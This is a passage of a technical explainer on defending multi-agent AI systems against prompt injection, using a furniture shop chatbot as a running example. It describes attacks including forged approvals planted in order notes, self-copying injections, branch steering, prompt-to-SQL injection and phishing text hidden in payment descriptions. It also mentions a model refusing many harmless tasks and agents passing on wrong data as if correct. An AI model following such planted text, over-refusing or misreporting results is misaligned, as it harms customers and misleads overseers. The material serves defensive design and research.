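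*ShadowCart* (Mussiba, 2026) uses a mock shop to show that a message from a genuine sender can still contain dishonest content. A developer installs a ready-made search agent that works properly for three orders, then replaces the seller's account and the delivery address with the attacker's. The checkout agent accepts both because they come from the expected agent. Checking the seller against an approved list and the address against the customer's usual one stopped both fraudulent orders. The perfect detection rate means little because this was a scripted demonstration with five orders, and the address check would also block honest customers sending gifts. Still, unlike a signature, both checks can catch false details sent by a genuine agent.

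Telling an agent where a message came from, even accurately, does little on its own to prevent attacks. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, labelled each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. This cut attack success by only 5%, but combining the label with a second marking method stopped every attack they tried.

Limiting tools is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on how a model interprets anything. In Paul and Nandy's tests, it stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role. But it would not stop the sofa refund, because the payment agent is supposed to issue refunds.

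### Injections that fail to spread

Many injections stop at the first agent. Lee and Tiwari found that when agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, ordinary injections often failed to get past two agents. A version that told each agent to copy the whole attack into its output, as a computer virus copies itself, spread further. It still succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent could see the full conversation. The older GPT-3.5 sometimes garbled the copy, while GPT-4o reproduced it more accurately once an attack had got through.

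In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (October 2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues put several agents in a group chat and gave one of them a secret. Attempts to extract the secret mostly failed. The agent revealed it once, and the others did not repeat it. They also tested a planner that passed requests to agents holding a secret or able to read files. Telling the secret-keeping agent to ignore its confidentiality rule failed in all five runs, but repeating the request up to 15 times succeeded in three of five.

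These results suggest that not every injection spreads, but they are weak evidence that a shop is safe. Each test had only three to five runs, and most used Llama 3 8B, a small, old model. Qiao and colleagues also write that when one agent in the group chat broke its rules, others often followed. More importantly, most of their attacks were requests for agents to do something their instructions forbade. The sofa note instead supplies a false fact without requesting anything, and the agents then follow their instructions correctly.

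### What recent models resist

Recent models are much better at ignoring planted instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted a standard set of injection tests to systems with a planner and several specialised agents, and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused more than half of the harmless tasks, so its low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's perfect score may be due more to the test's use of fixed attacks than to the model, since attacks in a large adaptive test elsewhere succeeded against every leading model included.

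Wang and Mannby found that explicit instructions failed in every case they tried, while forged records often worked. One forgery was a note from a senior archivist saying that everyone had misread the original, which is close to what the sofa customer wrote. Opus 5 accepted it in one of 180 trials when it read the files itself, and in 20 when Haiku 4.5 read them. GPT-5.6-sol never accepted it when it read the files itself, but did 44 times when the weaker GPT-5.6-terra read them. When the researchers used the strong model in both roles, errors fell to zero in one model family and one in the other. Most of the errors therefore came from using a weaker reader, and very few from the handoff itself.

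Having a strong model read the files isn't always enough either. A forged correction notice misled GPT-5.6-sol in 172 of 180 trials even when it read the files itself. When the researchers removed the two flaws that could give the notice away, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times and GPT-5.6-sol accepted it every time. The furniture shop's order note would have no such flaws unless the database recorded who wrote each field, and a better model cannot make up for a missing record.

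### Whether dividing the work raises the risk

OMNI-LEAK tested the SQL agent alone and then with a planner above it that could have caught the attack, using the same attack goal both times. When the attacker did not know the database layout, GPT-4.1 leaked roughly three to five times as often with the planner. GPT-4.1 mini also leaked more often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked slightly less.

*Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) compared a single GPT-4o agent with five ways of organising a team. In one set of prompt injection tests, the single agent fully carried out the harmful task 81.5% of the time. Three of the team designs had higher rates and two had lower rates, ranging from 70.7% to 99%. Of the harmful tasks set on copies of real websites, the single agent completed 46%, and the four team designs tested completed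 between 16% and 34%. How a planner shares information seems to matter more than the number of agents.

One cause of failure was giving agents very narrow instructions. An agent told only to click a button cannot tell that the click is part of something harmful. The furniture shop's payment agent has a similar limitation. Sending it the whole conversation might help it recognize harm, but would also expose it to the hostile text.

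The shop can avoid this choice by separating the fields that outsiders can write from those they cannot. The planner and the payment agent need to see the price, the delivery date and any approval in the staff-only column, but they rarely need the customer's own wording. This separation gives them the original evidence that prevented errors in Wang and Mannby's experiment without showing them text from outsiders.

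Dividing the work therefore lowers the risk when it keeps powerful tools away from text written by outsiders and gives later agents something reliable to check. It raises the risk when later agents receive only a summary, especially one from a weaker model. Builders have a financial reason to choose the second arrangement, because reading records uses many tokens and a small model processes them cheaply. If the furniture shop can afford only one strong model, the results for mixed systems suggest using it for the data agent, which reads the hostile text first.

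## Choosing an architecture that limits what a message can trigger

Giving the strongest model to the agent that reads hostile text makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the shop still relies on a model's judgement in 10,000 chats a day. A builder can also arrange the agents so that a misled model can do little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At the furniture shop, refunds, address changes and emails can do harm, while showing the opening hours can't. The rule also covers what the agent writes, because its output could leak a customer's details through a link or mislead the next agent.

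Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models. They think agents with narrow jobs can, and they describe six design patterns for building them. They support this by reasoning through ten applications but run no attack tests, so measured evidence has to come from systems that use the same ideas.

### Six patterns

In the action selector pattern, the model only picks from a fixed menu of actions. When a customer writes "where's my sofa?", the model picks "show order status", and ordinary code looks up the order and sends the result straight to the customer. The model never reads the result, so text hidden in an order note can't influence the model. The customer can still get the model to pick any action on the menu, so every action has to be safe for that customer to use. The chatbot also can't explain a result or handle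 a request that isn't on the menu.

Plan-then-execute lets the model use the results of lookups but fixes its actions before it sees them. If a customer asks for an email confirming a delivery date, the planner first plans to read the order and then email the address on the account. A hostile delivery note could change what the email says, but it couldn't add a refund to the plan. The customer's own message could add one, because the planner reads it before planning. The pattern also works badly when the next step depends on what a lookup finds, such as a lost order that needs replacing.

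Map-reduce suits requests that involve many pieces of untrusted text. If a customer asks which of two lamps is sturdier, a separate model call with no tools reads each review and returns one of three answers: sturdy, flimsy or not mentioned. Ordinary code then counts the answers for each lamp. A review with hidden instructions can corrupt only its own answer, and its writer could have done the same by lying about the lamp. Enough fake reviews would still skew the count. The shop pays for a model call per review and must choose the categories in advance, so a complaint that the lamp hums would go unreported.

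*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) introduces the dual model pattern, using the example of an assistant that reads and acts on its owner's email. A privileged model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them under placeholder names. If a customer asks how tall a seller's lamp is, the quarantined model finds the height in the description and the software stores it as HEIGHT. The privileged model writes "The lamp is HEIGHT tall", and the software fills in the number when it sends the reply. The seller could still state a false height or put a malicious link where the number belongs. The software can reject the link by accepting only numbers, but the privileged model can't detect an absurd height because it never reads the value.

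Code-then-execute replaces the list of steps with a short program. For "show me your cheapest dimmable lamp", the planner might write:

```
lamps = search_products("table lamp")
for lamp in sort_by_price(lamps):
    if ask_reader("Is it dimmable? yes or no", lamp.description) == "yes":
        show_product(lamp)
        break
```

Here `ask_reader` calls a quarantined model. The program can repeat steps and choose between them, but nothing in a product description can add a line to it. A dishonest seller can still make the program show the wrong lamp. The planner also has to know the format of each result and anticipate every possible case in advance.

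Context minimisation removes the customer's message before the system writes a reply. Suppose a customer asks the price of a sofa and adds text meant to win a discount. One model call turns the message into a catalogue query. A second call then writes the reply using only the query and its result. The added text could still distort the query, so the query should hold a product number and no free text. The reply also can't reflect details the query left out, such as the customer mentioning a narrow hallway.

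### A furniture retailer's chatbot

One of the ten applications that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider is a customer service chatbot for a furniture retailer. It answers questions about opening hours, prices and assembly, and handles tasks that customers could do themselves on the website, such as filing a return or cancelling an order. They assume that the chatbot doesn't read reviews and that its other material comes from inside the company, so the main danger is the customer's message. A prankster might get the chatbot to say something embarrassing, or an attacker might trick a customer into pasting in text that makes the chatbot leak the customer's data.

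The first design uses a classifier to decide whether each message is about furniture. This fails on mixed requests. Suppose a customer asks how wide a sofa is and also wants an essay on medieval history. The classifier gives one answer for the whole message, so "yes" lets the essay request through and "no" rejects the sofa question. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because neither answer is right.

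A stricter design uses the action selector pattern. The system compares each message with a list of approved requests by turning both into embeddings and calculating their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings, and a result close to 1 means they point in nearly the same direction. If the best match scores high enough, the system should run the approved request from the list and discard the customer's wording. Otherwise a message could resemble a price question closely enough to pass and still contain the essay request. The system will wrongly refuse honest requests that don't resemble any on the list. If a model has to write the reply, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest adding context minimisation.

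These two patterns may be enough for that retailer, but the furniture shop with four agents has more to protect. Its data agent reads reviews and sellers' descriptions, and its payment agent can issue refunds, which customers can't grant themselves on a website.

### CaMeL and what it costs

The most complete code-then-execute system is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools, and a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text. CaMeL also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, short functions called policies check the labels and allow or block the call.

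The system needs the labels because a correct program can still use a harmful value. For example, a program might email an invoice to an address that the quarantined model found in an order record. An attacker who could write in that record could supply a different address, but a policy that accepts only addresses from the customer's account would block the email.

CaMeL stops attacks well but completes fewer tasks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel settings. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on it, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own competing system completed 59. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its text after each attempt. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but lost the most usefulness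 on four of the five models tested.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded most often when the user's request was vague. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside text decide the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list", compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. The furniture shop can avoid the worst case by refusing requests such as "do whatever the seller's page says".

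CaMeL did worst in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test of 60 tasks, including shopping tasks, in which an agent has to change its plan along the way. For example, a checkout page may require the user to log in first. CaMeL blocked every attack with all four models in the main comparison, but completed no tasks. GPT-4o with no defence completed 53%.

AgentDyn is close to a worst case for fixed plans, because Li and colleagues designed every task to need replanning. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need it. A shop's common requests mostly follow steps its developers already know, so fixed plans should hurt its chatbot less than AgentDyn's results suggest.

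CaMeL also reduces task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on industrial maintenance tasks, with a separate copy protecting each agent. It cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Like the researchers, a shop would first have to document the format of every tool's results, because the planner must write its program before seeing any of them.

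### Attacks inside an approved plan

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They found that an attacker who couldn't add an action to the plan could still influence which of its existing branches ran, which they call branch steering. In one attack, the plan already told the agent to look for a cookie notice and click it, and an advertisement imitated that notice.

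The same thing could happen at the furniture shop. Suppose the customer whose delivery note contains a false manager approval writes, "Refund my sofa if a manager has approved it." The planner writes a program with a refund branch because the customer asked for one. If the quarantined model reads the note and reports an approval, the program pays the refund while still following its plan.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) argues that fixing the plan in advance works well for structured tools with known steps, but that agents operating a screen also need protection for the data passing through the plan. The sofa example suggests that a shop needs this protection too. Any branch that leads to a payment should depend only on fields that outsiders can't write, such as the staff-only approval column.

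CaMeLoT can check part of this before any tool runs. It models the program's possible paths and tests rules against all of them. The shop could require every path to read the staff-only column before reaching the refund tool. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the program. The method may reject some safe programs because it overestimates what loops can do. It also can't verify whether the information in a column is true.

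CaMeL's labels also have a gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models CaMeL mathematically and shows how the separation keeps an injected message from changing an email. But according to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same paper found that a value can keep its trusted label even when untrusted data determined which value the program used. The furniture shop should therefore keep its server-side checks even if it adopts CaMeL.

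A long chat creates another risk. If the chatbot quotes a hostile review in one reply, and the planner reads the whole conversation before planning the next request, the review reaches the planner as trusted input. *SPA* (2026) extends plan-first defences to sessions with several requests. A simpler option for the shop is to plan each request from a fresh record that leaves out earlier replies.

### When the customer is the attacker

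CaMeL and CaMeLoT both treat the user's request as trusted. Plan-then-execute, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, doesn't stop injections in the user's message either. Trusting the user suits a personal assistant, but a shop's customer may be dishonest. Such a customer could ask for a $1,200 refund on someone else's sofa, and the planner would write a correct program to pay it. CaMeL's protection against instructions hidden in reviews and order notes wouldn't prevent the refund.

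Research on customer service agents suggests this is a serious weakness. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer that tries to get around refund and cancellation rules for personal gain. Persuasion based on knowledge of the policy worked better than standard methods such as emotional manipulation.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a retailer's agents against simulated customers who didn't know the policy. The agents had 33 tools and instructions that explicitly banned what the customer wanted. When an agent refused, the customer changed tactics and tried again. The failure rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. These figures include cases where the agent refused the banned request but then failed to complete a legitimate one.

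Adding a defence that used ordinary code to check proposed actions against the policy and the database cut the average failure rate from about 39% to 31%, and adding one that used a second model cut it to 30%. When the customer first completed an unrelated honest request, the average failure rate for agents with no defence rose to 56%. All these attacks came from the customer and the tools were trustworthy, so keeping retrieved text away from the planner wouldn't have stopped them.

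The shop therefore has to combine isolation with permissions no wider than the customer's own rights. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend giving a booking assistant only its user's calendar access, so that a malicious user can't read or change anyone else's bookings. In the furniture shop, the login system would supply the account number, and the tools would reject any order from another account, even if an agent requested it.

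The chatbot needs both permissions and isolation. If it had only permissions, a hostile review could hijack an honest customer's chat and change the delivery address, because the customer is allowed to change it. Isolation keeps the review from starting that change, but without permissions a dishonest customer could still ask for someone else's refund. Permissions limit customers to their own accounts, so if a customer's only order is the $89 lamp, a misled payment agent can refund at most $89.

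The customer might still not be owed the $89. Customers are allowed to request a refund but not to approve one, so permissions can't determine whether it is owed. Server-side checks have to decide whether the policy allows the payment and how much to pay.

### Why securing each agent isn't enough

Paul and Nandy object that the six patterns were designed for single agents and don't address what happens when one agent's output becomes another's trusted input. The leak of job applicants' data described earlier supports their objection, because it happened even though all three agents in that test ran CaMeL.

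Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond one setup. They show that whenever agents call other agents as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted text, and agents can include results in later requests, at least one harmless user request lets the text affect an agent's plan. An agent only has to read the text and then use it in an instruction to another agent. If the agent has no other agents below it, the agent above can receive the result and include it in the next instruction it sends down.

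Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model can pass to tools or to a quarantined model but can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the earlier test, the planner would have had to send the applicant summary as data, so the hostile text in it could not have changed the notification agent's plan.

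In tests with five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent (individual CaMeL), and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past individual CaMeL did so by crossing from one agent to another. Multi-CaMeL's completion rate on the maintenance tasks was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than individual CaMeL's, and less than one point lower with the two strongest models. The attacks were fixed in advance, so the tests don't measure how well multi-CaMeL resists adaptive attacks. Multi-CaMeL also assumes that each agent takes instructions from only one other agent.

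Paul and Nandy are right about the patterns as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe them, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule already forbids outputs that could manipulate another agent, and a builder has to apply it to every message between agents. The furniture shop can do this without multi-CaMeL by having its agents send each other forms instead of sentences. A refund form with only an order number and a reason from a fixed list has no field for a claim that a manager approved the refund.

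Forms need checking too. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when an agent couldn't get the exact data requested, it sometimes returned data for a nearby date or machine, and the agent above it continued as if this were the requested data. The furniture shop's data agent might similarly return the wrong lamp order. Ordinary code should compare the order number in the result with the one in the request.

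### Matching requests to patterns

Most of the furniture shop's requests don't need a model to invent a plan. The table gives the simplest suitable pattern for each.

| Request | Pattern | What the models do | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | Action selector | Pick "opening hours" from the menu | Shows the stored hours |
| Order status | Action selector | Pick "order status" | Finds the logged-in customer's orders and shows the status and delivery date |
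| Product comparison | Map-reduce, then context minimisation | Sort each review into fixed categories; word the reply from the totals | Counts the answers and adds prices and sizes from the shop's own records |
| Return | Plan-then-execute | Identify the item and the reason | Checks ownership and the deadline, then creates the return |
| Refund | Plan-then-execute with context minimisation | Fill in a refund form; request the payment | Checks ownership, eligibility and the amount before paying |

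For returns and refunds, the shop's developers should write the plan themselves. The steps rarely change, and a customer can't persuade a planner to add a step if the planner is unable to add one. The shop could use code-then-execute for less predictable requests, such as cancelling every item that ships after Friday, but only with the same permissions and server-side checks. A shop that mainly handles the five requests in the table may not need CaMeL.

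### The redesigned shop

The redesigned shop keeps its four agents but narrows what each one reads and does. The intake agent still reads the customer's message and photo, but now it returns a form that gives the type of request, an order from the customer's account, a reason from a fixed list, and whether any damage is visible. If the message contains two requests, the intake agent fills in two forms. No other agent receives the original message.

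The planner matches each form to one of the plans the developers wrote. It can't add steps to a plan, and it writes replies using only approved fields. Its email tool sends only to the address on the customer's account.

The data agent runs the lookups the plan allows, and the results go into fixed fields. It no longer reads reviews, delivery notes or sellers' descriptions. When a plan needs any of this text, the software sends the text to a quarantined model, which can return only a number or an item from a fixed list. Product searches use the same quarantined model and can't reach customer records. The data agent can still change an address, but only in a plan for that purpose and after the shop has verified the customer.

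The payment agent receives the order number and the reason, and requests the refund. The refund tool takes the amount from the shop's records and checks the policy before it pays.

A legitimate refund still works in this design. The customer with the broken lamp sends the same message and photo. The intake agent fills in a form for order 20718 with the reason "arrived damaged" and marks the damage as visible. The refund plan finds that the order belongs to this customer and looks up the same details as before. The refund tool confirms them and pays $89.

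The sofa attack now fails. When the customer asks whether anything is outstanding on the order, the planner runs the order-status plan, which has no refund step and doesn't read the delivery note. If the customer asks for the refund directly and says a manager approved it, the refund tool checks the staff-only column and finds no approval. But the customer could still send a photo of someone else's broken lamp, because the architecture can't verify whose lamp it is.

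The redesign also leaves the chatbot unable to handle unusual requests. If 8% of the shop's 10,000 daily chats match no plan, staff have to handle 800 more chats a day. The shop can reduce that number by adding plans for common requests. If 300 of those customers want to move a delivery date, the developers can add a plan for that, limited to the customer's own undelivered orders and to dates the courier offers.

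## Giving agents access to the database

The redesigned data agent runs only the lookups that a plan allows. The shop still has to decide who writes the SQL for those lookups and what the agent's database account can access. These choices determine how much a misled agent can read or change.

### Four levels of access

The riskiest arrangement lets the model write any SQL it likes and run it on an account that can change every table:

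```
GRANT SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE
ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA shop TO data_agent;
```

An agent with full access to the database can answer new questions without a developer's help, but a hostile request could use that access to read or change any of the data. It could copy the customer list or set a sofa's price to one dollar. It could also write a false approval into the staff-only column that the refund tool checks, and the tool would then issue the refund.

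A read-only account prevents those changes:

```
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA shop TO data_agent;
```

An agent with read-only access can answer any question about the data, but developers have to build a separate tool for each kind of change, such as a new delivery address. A hostile request can still make the agent read every customer's records or tie up the database. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested requests designed to produce slow queries. On one open-source system, the successful ones took 46 times as long as normal requests on average, and eight ran past a 30-minute limit. The shop should therefore have the database cancel any query that takes more than a few seconds.

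The database itself has to enforce read-only access. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025) points to published vulnerabilities in supposedly read-only tools that let attackers bypass the restriction. A tool that only checks for the word SELECT can let through a query that calls a stored function, and the function may write data.

The third arrangement still lets the model write SQL, but shows it only the logged-in customer's rows. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table:

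```
CREATE VIEW my_orders AS
SELECT order_id, item, price, status, delivered_on
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = session_customer();

GRANT SELECT ON my_orders TO data_agent;
```

The function `session_customer()` returns the account number that the login system attached to the connection. The agent's database account can read the view but not the orders table, so a request for every order returns only this customer's orders. The view also omits the delivery note, so the model never sees the false approval on the sofa order. Developers must store the account number where the agent's database account can't change it. Some databases have session settings that any query can overwrite, and model-written SQL could switch customers if the number were stored there.

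With this view, the agent can't say how many buyers returned a lamp, because that answer depends on other people's orders. Adding totals would bring back some of the risk. Wang and colleagues describe how two permitted totals can reveal a private figure. Suppose the agent reports that all customers in a region spent $64,200, and that all customers outside one postcode spent $63,000. If only one customer lives in that postcode, the difference of $1,200 is what that person spent. A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, since both totals cover many people. The shop can avoid the problem by publishing a few fixed totals and not letting the model choose the groups.

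The safest arrangement takes SQL away from the model. Developers write each query in advance:

```
SELECT item, price, status, delivered_on
FROM orders
WHERE order_id = :order_id
  AND customer_id = :session_customer;
```

The model chooses this query and supplies the order number, and ordinary code checks that the number is whole. The login system supplies the customer number. A hostile request can therefore retrieve only four facts about one of the customer's own orders. The drawback is that the chatbot can't answer questions the developers didn't foresee. If a customer asks which of their orders included brass fittings, the shop has to pass the chat to staff or write another query.

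Parameterised queries protect the shop only if developers write the whole command. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) explain in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* that when the model writes the structure of the query, the hostile part may be the command itself rather than a value inserted into it.

The furniture shop can choose different levels for different data. It can use fixed queries for customers' records and let the model write SQL against a read-only copy of the catalogue that contains prices and sizes but no reviews or sellers' descriptions. Customers could then ask unusual questions about products, and a misled agent would find nothing private there.

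### Tests of prompt-to-SQL injection

Prompt-to-SQL injection is a prompt injection that makes a model write a harmful database query. Pedro, Castro and colleagues (2023) described it in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*. The full version of that work, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues), was the first systematic study of the problem.

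The researchers built a job board with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. The chatbot ran on LangChain, a popular toolkit for connecting models to other software, and its database account had full permissions on every table. They tried seven attacks, 20 times each. Six worked every time. The seventh was a planted job advert that made the chatbot say there were no jobs. It worked every time on a simple version of the chatbot and 60% of the time on a version that could run several queries per question.

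All seven models tested were vulnerable, including GPT-4, although two of them were not reliable enough to complete every test. Two hired security analysts then attacked five open-source applications. They succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of attack, application and model, according to the study's results table. One application's code blocked any query that changed data, which ruled out the two attacks that depended on changing it.

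The researchers also tested four defences:

- **Query checking:** software rejects anything except a SELECT.
- **Query rewriting:** software changes each query so that it sees only the current user's rows, much as the view does.
- **Preloading:** the application puts the user's own data into the prompt, so the model needs fewer queries.
- **A second model:** it reads the query results and looks for hostile text before the main model sees them.

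| Attack | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot to delete a table | Query checking |
| Asking it to change records | Query checking |
| Asking it to copy out the users table | Query rewriting; preloading |
| Talking it out of a written ban on changes | Query checking |
| Talking it out of a written ban on reading other users' data | Query rewriting; preloading |
| Planting text that makes it give false answers | Second model |
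| Planting text that makes it change another user's email address | Query checking; second model |

Query checking and rewriting each took less than two milliseconds. They did not stop one attack, in which planted text produces false answers, because it works through a legitimate query. Only the second model caught it. In a larger test, this model detected 99.55% of 1,120 planted texts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. However, the attacks in that test weren't adaptive, so an attacker who adjusts to the defense might do better.

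### Where the customer number comes from

One of those seven attacks shows why a chatbot can't rely on text to establish who is asking. Pedro and colleagues put the logged-in user's correct ID number, taken from the login system, into the prompt and told the model to return only that user's data. A user could still get someone else's data by claiming to be that person, because the model's input then contained two statements about the user's identity and nothing forced the model to use the true one.

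A false claim can also come from the database. Wang and colleagues planted forged statements about identity and access rights in stored data, then tested one open-source system with four different models. The attack succeeded in 24% of tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, 16% with GPT-5.2, 4% with Gemini 3 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also note that many such systems connect through one shared account that can read far more data than most users are allowed to see. The database then can't identify the user behind a request, so it can't correct the model's mistake.

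The furniture shop can remove the question from the model entirely by leaving the customer number out of the tool's inputs:

```
order_status(order_id, customer_id)   # unsafe: the model supplies both
order_status(order_id)                # the software adds the customer
```

The second version gives the model no way to enter a false claim into the query, even if the model treats the claim as true. If the model requests another customer's order, the query returns no rows.

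Fixed queries don't protect customers' data if developers forget the ownership condition. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount a public report about a real chatbot that took an order number from the conversation and ran a fixed lookup without checking whether the order belonged to the person asking. Order numbers were predictable and the chatbot didn't limit requests, so an outsider could try one number after another and collect other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The last line of the furniture shop's query makes the check that this chatbot lacked. Without that line, the shop's fixed query would be less safe than free SQL on the `my_orders` view.

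### What newer systems resist

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried techniques similar to those of Pedro and colleagues on newer models and couldn't get them to work. They concluded that simple commands to ignore earlier instructions no longer reliably override a model.

Better-prepared attacks by Wang and colleagues were much more successful. The attacks used real table and column names and hid SQL in data that the agent would read. In the same open-source system, they succeeded in 44% of tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% with GPT-5.2, compared with 24% with the other two models. Each figure comes from only 25 attacks, and the team counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply. Still, the results give builders little reason to trust a newer model with unrestricted SQL.

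The product around the model made a large difference. Databricks' commercial data agent blocked every attack of this kind, while Google's BigQuery agent let 24% through. But when planted documents contradicted the database or the official policy, both services gave the attacker's answer in at least 80% of tests. An agent with well-designed permissions can therefore still report a false return deadline if a planted document looks more authoritative than the real policy.

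In August 2025, the security company Zenity showed that a customer service agent can expose complete customer records when its account has too much access. Microsoft had published a video about an agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. According to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025), Zenity built a replica of that agent, connected it to a test copy of the customer database Salesforce, and got it to reveal its tools and hand over the records. No real customer data leaked.

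Microsoft fixed the weakness and, according to Zenity's own account, *Pwn the Enterprise*, paid an $8,000 reward. The fix stopped the particular injection Zenity had used but didn't narrow what such an agent's account can read, which each company decides when it builds an agent. Zenity also says it found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that these remain open to similar attacks, but neither account describes testing each one, so the number is better read as a count of possible targets.

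### Hostile text in a customer's own records

Row permissions would not have prevented an attack that researchers demonstrated on the AI assistant of the Dutch bank bunq, because the hostile text was in a record the victim was allowed to see. Vissers and Van hamme published the case in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (April 2026). Their company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and was testing the assistant.

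The attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes the injection in the payment's description field, which the bank stores with the transaction. When the victim later opens the bank's app and asks the assistant for recent transactions, the assistant retrieves this payment with the others, and the model follows the instructions in the description. In the demonstration, it showed the victim a fake request to log in again. The request was far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the victim's real transactions.

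The assistant's existing filters missed the text because it looked like ordinary transaction data and caused harm only once the model read it alongside the victim's question. Vissers and Van hamme discussed several repairs with bunq, including giving the model fewer of these fields and restricting the links it could show, and they say the bank's changes fixed the problem. They don't publish the attack text or a success rate, so outsiders can't judge how often the attack would have worked. The route is plausible, though, because anyone who can send a payment can write in that field.

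At the furniture shop, a seller's message about a delivery could do the same thing. `session_customer()` would correctly let the message through because it belongs to the customer's order. The shop therefore has to leave such fields out of its queries, as `my_orders` does with the delivery note. If the customer wants to read a seller's message, ordinary code can display it on the page without passing it through a model. For agents that analyse databases, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest going further and having generated code process the results, so that no model reads them. The agent then can't tell whether the results answer the question, which is a significant loss for open-ended analysis but a small one for an order status.

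Keeping untrusted text out of the prompt is safer than adding a written warning about it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert-ticket assistant and planted a review that directed it to a private web address. Adding a list of permitted addresses to the prompt cut the attack's success from five in ten to zero with one model, but raised it from six in ten to ten in ten with Llama 3.3. Those were repeated attempts in one conversation, so the exact numbers mean little. But the planted review claimed that the list had changed, and a prompt can't reliably make a model trust the original list over such a claim.

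### When an employee's session reads the record

Row permissions give even less protection when the reader is an employee. A support worker has to open many customers' records, so rules that limit each customer to their own rows can't apply in the same way. In OMNI-LEAK, the planted text took effect when a privileged employee asked a harmless question.

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, written for the security vendor Trend Micro, describes a similar attack on a purpose-built agent with a sample database of customers and sales. A customer puts hostile text in a feedback or delivery field. When a service representative later asks the agent to summarise that customer's purchases, the agent reads the text and sends the representative's colleagues a phishing email disguised as a notice from the IT department. No permission check failed, because the representative was allowed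 to read the record and the agent was allowed to send email.

Park also got the agent to query restricted tables despite written rules against it by repeatedly associating those tables with the logged-in user's name. Another attack planted text in a store of saved answers that the system searched by meaning, so that anyone who asked a similar question could retrieve it. The article demonstrates all three attacks but gives no success rates. The furniture shop can prevent the last attack by never saving one customer's text in a store that serves others.

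An attack can also change records. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's researchers submitted a hostile support case through a public web form. When a sales representative asked Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, the assistant replaced every contact's email address with one the researchers controlled. Messages meant for customers would then have gone through the researchers' server. The attack worked only if the company had enabled an optional action, and Salesforce told Zenity that it was working on a fix. Row permissions wouldn't have stopped the changes because the representative was allowed to make them.

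The remedy is to limit the employee's session to the task at hand. Suppose the furniture shop gives its support staff an assistant. When an employee opens a chat, the ticket system can attach that customer's number to the assistant's database connection, just as the login system does when a customer signs in. Hostile text from that customer could then reach only that customer's records. The employee can still look up other people on an ordinary screen that no model reads. Refund approvals belong on that screen too, because if the assistant could write to the staff-only column, a customer could use a note to make it approve their refund.

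### Keeping unsafe fields out of prompts

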